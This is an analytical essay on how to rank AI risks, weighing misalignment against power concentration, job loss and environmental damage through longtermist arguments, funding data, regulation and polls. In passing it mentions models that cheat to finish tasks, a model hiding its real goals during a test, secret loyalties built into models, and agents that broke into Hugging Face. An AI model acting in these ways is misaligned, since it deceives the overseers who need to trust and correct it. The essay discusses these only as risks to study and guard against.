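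The paper deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, which is the most important possibility for a ranking of AI risks. An aligned superintelligence might defend people against pandemics, wars and other AI systems, and its arrival could plausibly reduce the risk within a century. If the perils ended with this century and later risk were one in a million per century, cutting today's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20,000 centuries. Someone who gave this possibility a 1% chance would still have to value that cut at about 200 centuries.

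The constant-risk model is therefore a good objection to anyone who assumes a long future without explaining how humanity survives. It is a weaker objection to someone who expects AI to make the world permanently safe. But that person should also worry about tyranny, because a system strong enough to prevent every later catastrophe could probably also prevent any revolution.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

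If a 1% chance of a very long future can outweigh everything else, a one-in-a-trillion chance could do the same. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble would save a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who chooses it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory that requires such gambles fanatical.

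Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject consistently. Most people would accept a 1% cut in their chance of any good outcome, say from 50% to 49.5%, if the outcome became ten times as good. After about 2,750 such trades, they would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous good. Someone who refuses that final gamble has to refuse at least one of the trades, even though each seemed worth taking. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that theories that refuse one have other strange consequences, including extreme caution.

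Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that the probabilities may not be so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers people fanatics for wearing a helmet on such a ride. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. They are less sure about individual donors, since if $10 billion were needed for the same effect, a $10,000 donation would have only a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference.

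The objection is therefore much stronger against some donations than against ranking misalignment first. Even the superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance. That is higher than most homeowners' chance of a serious fire in a given year, and people insure against fire without needing a philosophical argument to do so.

### Effects that fade or backfire

The objection that effects wash out over time applies to every attempt to shape the distant future, not only to dictatorships. Greaves and MacAskill accept it for some decisions, but not for those that could change which persistent state the world ends up in. Their reply is strongest for extinction because it is irreversible.

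Foreseeing how our actions will affect future generations is a separate problem. Even a shopping trip can change who meets whom, and so which people exist centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill think such unpredictable effects cancel out, because they are as likely to be good as bad. An alignment project differs because it has an intended effect, which it should be at least somewhat more likely to achieve than to backfire. But intending to improve the future may not be enough. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to do so by spreading Christianity by force, with no idea that science would matter more.

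A more recent case, and one harder to dismiss, is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 in the hope of reducing the risks of AI. OpenAI has since done important safety research, but it has also done as much as anyone to speed up the race to build more powerful systems. Experts still disagree about whether the grant helped.

This kind of doubt should lower the estimates, but not always to zero. If a project has a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. If nobody can tell which is more likely, the expected value is zero, however many people the future contains. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to be so pessimistic about AI safety as a whole. That seems right for research into detecting hidden goals. It is less clear for a project that makes AI both safer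 and more useful, because companies may then build AI faster.

### People who may never exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. With today's population, the second war kills only 82 million more people than the first. Parfit thought the second was many times worse, because it also prevents all later lives. People with a person-affecting view would disagree, because they think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On their view, people who never live can't miss anything, just as a couple who decide not to have a child don't harm the child.

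This removes the unborn from the case against extinction, but not necessarily from the case against tyranny. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if superintelligence arrives, there will probably be a large population either way, and the question is how well its members live. Many person-affecting views let us compare those lives even if different people live them. Under such a view, using the figures in the earlier table, a 1% chance of endless tyranny would still count as the equivalent of 50 trillion lives, while a 10% chance of extinction would count as 820 million. Rejecting one part of longtermism could therefore move power concentration far above extinction in the ranking.

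A stricter person-affecting view also excludes the victims of tyranny. A dictatorship would change when people met and had children, so almost everyone alive under it in 2300 would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, it would not have made them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reject this view, partly because similar reasoning would excuse most of the damage from climate change. This objection is strong, since few people think we may ruin the climate just because doing so changes who is born.

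Others accept that future people count but give them less weight the later they live. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 21,000 lives in a thousand years, and the entire future counts for only about as much as a century at today's level. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of this kind would defeat their argument. Most philosophers reject such discounting, because it is hard to see why a death should matter less if it happens later. In one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

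### The political objection

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to longtermism as a political force. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the race for AGI to a group of related ideologies, including longtermism, that they argue descends from the eugenics movement. They think promises to benefit all of humanity let companies harm marginalised people and gather power while avoiding responsibility. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions, has also criticised longtermism on political grounds.

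The history of an idea is weak evidence about whether it is true, and Bostrom's arithmetic does not depend on eugenics. Longtermism also offers one of the strongest arguments against letting AI companies gather power, because a permanent oligarchy would be among the worst possible outcomes.

Gebru and Torres are more convincing about how people can use the numbers. The highest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates of future lives is ten billion times the lowest, so almost anyone with an expensive project can find a figure that justifies it. People living in the year 3000 can't tell today's funders that the project was useless, whereas a village that receives no bednets can complain now. Greaves and MacAskill deny that long-term benefits would justify atrocities, and note that France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. But that doesn't rule out a foundation quietly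 moving its malaria budget to AI research, which their figures would support.

### A case that needs no future people

The argument from numbers is especially difficult for governments. If cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, a government that considered only the number of lives should let 99 million of its own citizens die to achieve that cut. No democracy would accept this. Shulman and Thornley conclude in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument and don't need to.

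They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method governments already use for road safety and pollution. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. A 0.38% chance of extinction would mean about 1.3 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. A programme that reduced this risk by a hundredth would save about 13,000 expected lives, worth about $130 billion. Many of those people would die of other causes before 2100, so half that figure may be more realistic. If the chance of extinction were only 0.01%, the same proportional reduction would be worth at most $3.4 billion, which could still fund a lot of alignment research.

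Shulman and Thornley would add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, which is more than nothing but much less than everything they own. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, thinks this concedes too much. He argues that, according to many moral traditions, it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and worth much extra effort to avoid.

If only people alive today count, extinction is still the worst thing AI could do to them. But on this view, a tyranny that lasts a million years is no worse than one that outlives its current subjects by a day, so permanence no longer matters in itself. Someone who dislikes longtermism but still ranks a permanent dictatorship as far worse than a temporary one is giving weight to future people.

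### What delay costs people alive today

The case based on present lives is less straightforward because people alive today could also gain a great deal from superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

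In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

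Bostrom has since explained that he doesn't consider a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation leaves out a lot, including most people's refusal to bet their lives on a 3% chance of living for centuries. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33% on average, and people of different ages would disagree. The limit would be 25% for a 20-year-old with 60 years left, but 77% for an 85-year-old with six.

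Even in Bostrom's own models, it is usually best to wait before launching, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. The best delay is typically less than ten years, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in a reply under his online post of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered.

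The choice of who counts can greatly change how long a delay is justified to reduce the risk of extinction. If superintelligence would soon prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million expected lives among people alive today, which justifies a delay of about 16 months. *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, included future people and found that the same reduction justified a delay of more than ten million years. If superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing those deaths among people alive today, the 16 months would become about 13 years.

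Misalignment remains just as dangerous, because in Bostrom's model extinction deprives people of the centuries they might have had as well as the 40 years they expect now. But for someone who counts only present people, a long pause does a lot of harm for the risk it removes, because it delays cures. Alignment research that doesn't delay them looks much better.

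## From the largest risk to the first priority

A million-dollar donation can fund only a little more work on one of AI's risks. Funding work on the largest risk can therefore be a poor use of the money if that work would achieve little or many people already do it.

### What one more dollar achieves

Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky developed a way to compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours later published a version with exact definitions by Owen Cotton-Barratt, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. Multiplying the three cancels most of the units and leaves the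 good done per extra dollar.

```
Importance     =  good done ÷ % of the problem solved
Tractability   =  % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
Neglectedness  =  % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Importance × tractability × neglectedness  =  good done ÷ extra dollar
```

Suppose that risk B is half as large as risk A but receives a tenth of the money, and that a 1% increase in spending on either risk reduces it by 0.02%.

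| All figures invented | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 million | 50 million |
| Spending now | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of the risk this removes | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Expected lives saved | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The extra million saves five times as many lives if it goes to B, the smaller risk. But A would be the better choice if work on B were less than a fifth as tractable as work on A, and tractability can vary by far more than that. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources for a problem might reduce its damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow.

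A would also rank first if useful work on B done under other names brought B's true funding above $500 million. B would also lose its lead if projects on it often backfired. If each project had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would be only a fifth as large, which would put B level with A.

The size of the donation matters too. B becomes less neglected as it receives money, and once its total funding reaches $500 million, it is no better than A. A foundation with a billion dollars to spend should therefore give B the first $400 million and divide the rest between the two.

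*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, and that even a quick look at a problem tells people more than its neglectedness does. This is a good objection when a funder has proposals to compare. A field may have little money because nobody has thought of anything useful to do in it. Returns can also rise for a while as a very small field grows, since a lone auditor of AI models achieves little without colleagues to check the work and a regulator to act on it. Neglectedness is most useful for deciding where to look for proposals.

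### Who has the money and the staff

About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens of people each, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of a few dozen people trying to stop AI from concentrating power, few of them full-time. By September 2025 it had found one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, although private donors had given more.

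Funding for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One grant of $160 million went to a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the researcher who put the chance of extinction at about 50%.

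Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. This total counts some money twice because it passes through two funders, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Many of the figures are also guesses. Even so, the field is much larger than it was in 2017, when it spent about $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. An extra million dollars would have increased the field's money by 11% then, compared with about 0.05% now. Alignment work is therefore far less neglected than it was when many of the arguments for funding it first appeared, although there are many more good projects to fund.

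These totals don't separate misalignment from power concentration. MacAskill guesses that people in effective altruism and AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into AI-enabled power concentration, after adjusting for quality. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good.) The staff numbers fit his range, with a ratio of 25 to 1 if "a few dozen" means 40.

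The order could depend on whether misalignment gets closer to 10 or 100 times as much funding as power concentration. In the earlier illustration with an 80% chance of obedient AI, AI takeover caused 246 million expected deaths among people alive today, about 60 times the 4 million caused by human seizures of power. If the two problems were equally tractable, the next dollar should go to misalignment if the funding gap is tenfold and to power concentration if it is a hundredfold. For someone who counts future generations, a much smaller gap would be enough to favor power concentration, because permanent tyranny would weigh far more.

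Environmental damage and job loss in general are much less neglected. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023, and rich countries spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on unemployment benefits, job centres and training. Almost none of this money is specifically for harm from AI. That hardly matters for the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre or a cement works. It matters more for jobs, since a retraining scheme designed for redundant steelworkers may do little for a graduate who can't find work. Gradual disempowerment is even more neglected, because existing welfare systems assume that most people work and pay tax.

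General work on democracy also helps against power concentration, but only partly. Judges, election officials and anti-corruption lawyers all make it harder to seize control of a country, so counting only the few dozen specialists makes the problem look more neglected than it is. But very few of these people have the technical skills to find a secret loyalty in an AI model.

### A dollar is different from a person

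Someone choosing a career may reach a different answer from someone donating money. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from a recruitment appeal, but it is consistent with how fast the foundation is growing.

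If a fund has millions of dollars waiting for someone to assess proposals, another good assessor could help much more than another donation. A small donor might do better by funding something that large foundations can't or won't support. A government might do better by paying its own AI specialists enough to keep them, since the companies they regulate can pay far more.

Power concentration is one of the clearest cases of a large, neglected risk that still shouldn't receive every available dollar. 80,000 Hours ranks it among the most pressing problems, yet advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly. Badly planned efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince each faction that its rivals are about to do so and that it should act first. The field needs people with good political judgement more than it needs extra staff, and a tenfold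 increase in staff could make matters worse if the new people were careless.

### Why longtermists moved towards power concentration

Many longtermists who once worried mostly about extinction now rank human power grabs as an equal or greater concern, though few have written down why. In 2026, one longtermist asked others about the change and heard several explanations.

Alignment looks more promising than many expected. Language models can now work out what someone means from a short, vague request, though it once seemed that AI might never understand what people wanted. When models do something other than what was asked, their aim is usually easy to understand. For example, they may cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment than before, so each additional person may contribute less.

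The pace of AI progress could help people who want power. AI has improved continuously and fairly fast, which may give a few executives or officials enough time to plan how to control it, but legislatures too little time to stop them. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to make such plans. If progress took many decades, governments could adapt.

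The US federal government has also opposed AI safety laws more than longtermists expected, and has shown less respect for the separation of powers. That makes it easier to imagine either a company or a president escaping the usual checks.

The hack of Hugging Face weakens the point about alignment, because the agents broke into a real company even though their aim was easy to understand. But the shift only requires alignment to be going better than people feared, since human power grabs would then make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

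The same longtermist warned that some causes of the shift may be sociological. The struggle over OpenAI's board made the ambition of AI executives vivid, even to people who already knew about it in theory. Political division in the United States makes defending democracy feel urgent. Longtermists also have more allies who don't share their concern for the distant future and who find dictatorship more believable than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious reason to talk about power.

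The number of people who have changed their minds is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though this doesn't show that the shift is wrong. The person who collected the explanations now gives somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but still doubts that they are equally important, because the effects of most attempts to shape politics fade.

### The February 2026 summit

In February 2026, MacAskill ran a small survey at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk. He asked people to imagine assigning one highly capable person to any of nine areas. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. The nine areas did not include job loss or environmental damage.

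Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they may not have been typical. The question was also about which problem one more person should work on, so someone could put power concentration first because hardly anyone works on it, while believing that misalignment is the larger danger.

The organisers ran a separate survey and received 59 responses that they could publish. Of these respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI. On misaligned AI, the average answer leaned very slightly towards fewer resources, although people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. The median respondent nevertheless estimated a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100.

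One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had recommended essays promoting work on human takeovers before asking for their views. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. The critic also thought the question was confusing. Some people may have asked for more money for everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and so had to cut something. Both surveys are therefore better evidence of what one network considers neglected than of how dangerous each risk is.

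People in other professions put other risks first. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed US national security practitioners between April and July 2026. According to its *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI among the top three threats to the country, more than chose any other threat.

### Remedies that help against several harms

A funder doesn't always have to choose between harms, because the same work can address more than one. An engineer who finds that a model hid its real goals during a test needs a safe way to report it, and so does an engineer whose chief executive has ordered a secret loyalty built into a model. The experts who drafted the safety rules in the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI recommended a special channel for such reports, including anonymous ones, because existing protections have gaps. Their statement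 appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Outside audits can also help against both dangers. Better security inside AI companies would make it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for insiders to tamper with its training. 80,000 Hours notes that such measures are hard for a would-be dictator to misuse, unlike a detailed study of how to carry out a coup.

Slower development could help against all four harms, but it works best if every leading developer slows down. If one government project continues in secret while everyone else stops, the pause could give the project's leaders the advantage that others fear. A pause that delays public release but lets a company keep using its strongest models internally has the same weakness.

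One reader of 80,000 Hours' article on power concentration complained that it left out a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Such a ban would directly reduce the risk of AI takeover. But a few people might be able to seize a country using AI much less capable than superintelligence, so a ban would have to be earlier and stricter to prevent that.

| Remedy | AI takeover | Power concentration | Job loss | Environmental damage |
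|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps when companies break pollution rules |
| Outside audits of models | Helps | Helps if auditors look for secret loyalties | Little effect | Little effect |
| Slower development everywhere | Helps if researchers use the time | Helps if nobody is exempt | Gives people time to adjust | Slows the growth in energy use |
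| One central AI project | May help by ending the race | Makes it much worse | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open release of strong models | Probably makes it worse | Helps against exclusive access | Unclear | Unclear |

### When one remedy increases another risk

A single developer with no rivals would have less reason to rush safety work. It could also keep the strongest models away from terrorists, and if one country controlled all advanced AI, the great powers would be less likely to fight over it. But whoever controlled that developer would have more power than any ruler in history. Trying to create such a monopoly could also be dangerous, because companies and countries that expected to lose everything might take desperate risks to win.

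Open release does the reverse by spreading capabilities widely, as Zuckerberg wants, so no small group has them to itself. But once anyone can download a model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. More people could then use it to make a weapon or run it without supervision.

The choice between these policies depends on how someone ranks the harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a central project would cut the chance of AI takeover from 6% to 4% but raise the chance of permanent rule by a small group from 1.6% to 4%. If half of all takeovers end in extinction, the lower takeover risk would save 82 million expected lives. If permanent rule would kill 50 million people, the higher risk of it would lead to 1.2 million expected deaths. Someone who ranks harms by deaths among people alive today would therefore favour the project. Someone who cares most about freedom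 would oppose it, because the combined chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future rises from 7.6% to 8%.

Even remedies against power concentration can conflict. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a chief executive harder, but may make one by a president easier. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, explains in *New 80k problem profile* that some specialists mainly fear company leaders and others heads of state. They also disagree about whether a power grab or the slow loss of people's economic value matters more. While these questions remain open, the safest projects are probably those that give neither company leaders nor heads of state sole control.

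Some arrangements can soften the conflict between safety and freedom. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, and releasing safer ones widely. Governments could also encourage companies to build data centres in several democracies, so that no single country could switch off everyone else's AI. These arrangements would be slower and more prone to leaks than a single project, but they don't require anyone to trust one group of people forever.

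### Which harms the rules cover

Laws and company policies also set priorities, because they determine which risks a company's staff must study before releasing a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks.

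- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- Loss of human control over a model
- Help with large cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The loss of control category here clearly covers misalignment, but not a coup with obedient AI, since the people running the coup would have perfect control of their models. The manipulation category covers part of what a would-be dictator might do, such as deceiving voters, but not the use of robot soldiers.

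Signatories also have to look for other risks, and the European Commission's text gives concentration of power, economic security and the environment as examples. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, among other conditions. A company could argue that an older model replaces clerks just as well, or that a data centre's gas turbines pollute the air regardless of what the model can do. Early drafts of the code also listed infringement of fundamental rights among the main risks, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU’s General Purpose AI Code*.

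OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a narrower set of risks: biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A risk must meet several criteria to qualify. For example, it must be new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Lost jobs and carbon emissions mostly fail because they build up slowly and governments can do something about them. Gradual disempowerment might be impossible to remedy, but nobody has a good way to test a single model for it.

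OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about the company's legal duties, brings manipulation back. It covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, as the EU code does. Regulation therefore seems to have widened what OpenAI assesses. The original list may also change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the list, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

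Google DeepMind (2025) also focuses on severe threats, and sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. None of these company lists has a category for job loss, environmental damage or a seizure of power by the company's own leaders.

| Harm | EU code | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Signatories must assess loss of control | Tracks self-improvement and studies autonomy | Few |
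| Power concentration | An example to consider | Not tracked | Constitutions, criminal law and competition law |
| Job loss | Economic security is an example to consider | Not tracked | Notice of mass dismissals, unemployment benefits |
| Environmental damage | An example to consider | Not tracked | Pollution permits, carbon prices and energy reporting |

Leaving out the environment is fairly easy to defend. The EU makes large data centres report their energy and water use, and power stations there must pay for their carbon emissions. American law requires permits for large sources of air pollution. People can disagree about who needs a permit, as in the dispute over xAI's turbines, but a model's safety team could hardly settle that.

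Labour law has a larger gap. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice before mass layoffs, and European employers have to consult workers' representatives. But the clearest sign of harm so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people, and employers don't have to notify anyone when they stop hiring trainees. Unemployment insurance often does little for these young people, because they haven't worked long enough to qualify.

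Power concentration is the hardest omission to justify. Every country forbids coups, but those laws are of little use once a coup has succeeded. Competition authorities can break up a monopoly, but they don't check whether someone has trained a model to secretly serve their own interests. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a coup would need most. A company is badly placed to judge whether its own chief executive might seize power, so adding this risk to its list would help only if outsiders did the checking.

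## Checking whether attention to extinction crowds out other harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction take attention or resources away from AI's other harms. If they are right, putting misalignment first means less help for people who lose their jobs or breathe dirtier air, a harm that estimates of misalignment risk leave out. Otherwise, a minister can take extinction seriously without hurting other causes.

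The claim that attention to extinction crowds out other harms can mean four different things. People who hear about extinction might worry less about jobs. News outlets might run fewer stories about data centres. Foundations and researchers might leave other fields for AI safety. Or legislatures might pass fewer laws on employment and pollution. Evidence for one of these may not support another. For example, voters could care about jobs as much as ever while their parliament spends its limited time on superintelligence.

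### How one worry could displace another

The 2023 essay in Noema explains how attention to extinction might crowd out other harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders pay for whatever society treats as a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so interest in a dramatic subject can spread well beyond those who first raised it. Some remedies for different harms also conflict, as with limits on the open release of models.

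Mollick made a simpler version of the argument to Mills in November 2026. He complained that if the panic about AI becomes a panic about everyone dying, people won't be able to talk about anything else, such as policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

This shows that displacement is possible, but attention to extinction can also come at the expense of topics other than AI. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year, two of them on AI and jobs. If the warnings lead it to replace three hearings on transport or farming with hearings on extinction, it still holds both hearings on jobs. If it keeps to two hearings on AI and gives one to extinction, the time for jobs is halved. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume a claim of displacement is false, although displacement does sometimes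 happen. That seems too general, since the likelihood of displacement probably differs between a newspaper, a foundation and a parliament.

### Does the extinction story serve the AI industry?

Some critics think the distraction is convenient for AI companies. Lennard found the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also argued that those who profit from AI would probably profit from investment in AI safety. A November 2026 essay in The Algorithmic Bridge accuses the industry of changing the subject by answering every complaint with a promise about the future, such as telling someone whose electricity bill has gone up that AI will cure cancer. On this account, the industry's promises distract people at least as much as its warnings do.

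The usual reply is that executives gain little by calling their own product lethal. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it a risky strategy because it would probably make the public and policymakers more worried and lead to more regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning the authorities about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to spread alarm. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. One of the paper's co-authors also has a stake in the debate, as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

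The reply is good evidence against a deliberate plot, but companies could still benefit from the warnings even if they didn't plan to. A chief executive can warn about superintelligence, gain a reputation for responsibility, and oppose any law that would cost the company money this year. Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their interests than their warnings are. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen were among those who put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation.

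Companies can also benefit from the distraction claim. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among those saying that current problems deserve full attention. A vice president at Google co-wrote the Noema piece with three others. A company that sells AI today may well prefer a debate about biased software to one about shutting down its data centres.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

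The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. Nobody took part twice.

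Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with short opening texts, on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated AI's benefits, its existential risks, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job loss. They rated whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The February study asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi later thought that its question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions.

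The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
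| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

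Only the May result for impact supports the distraction claim. The drop was less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and it did not reappear in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one per category. The May result deserves little weight, but it is a reason to run the test again.

A more basic limitation is that participants rated each risk separately. A person can give both extinction and job loss nine out of ten, so the ratings can't show which one they would drop if they had time for only one. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with weeks of news, and stated worries may not change how anyone votes or donates. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody in the study was allocating a budget or drafting a law.

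*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

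### What Americans worried about after the September warnings

People saw far more than five headlines about the warnings of autumn 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

Three weeks later, a survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The survey, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, also has useful results by party.

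| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide things without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| Opposes a new data centre in their community | 72% | 81% | 58% |

Democrats worry more than Republicans about everything in the table, including extinction. If fear of extinction strongly displaced other worries, Democrats should be less concerned than Republicans about inequality and data centres. The pattern doesn't prove that one worry leads to another, because distrust of technology companies could cause all of them.

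Other polls had similar results. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that Anthropic's own survey found job loss was the top worry in every state, at 64% nationally.

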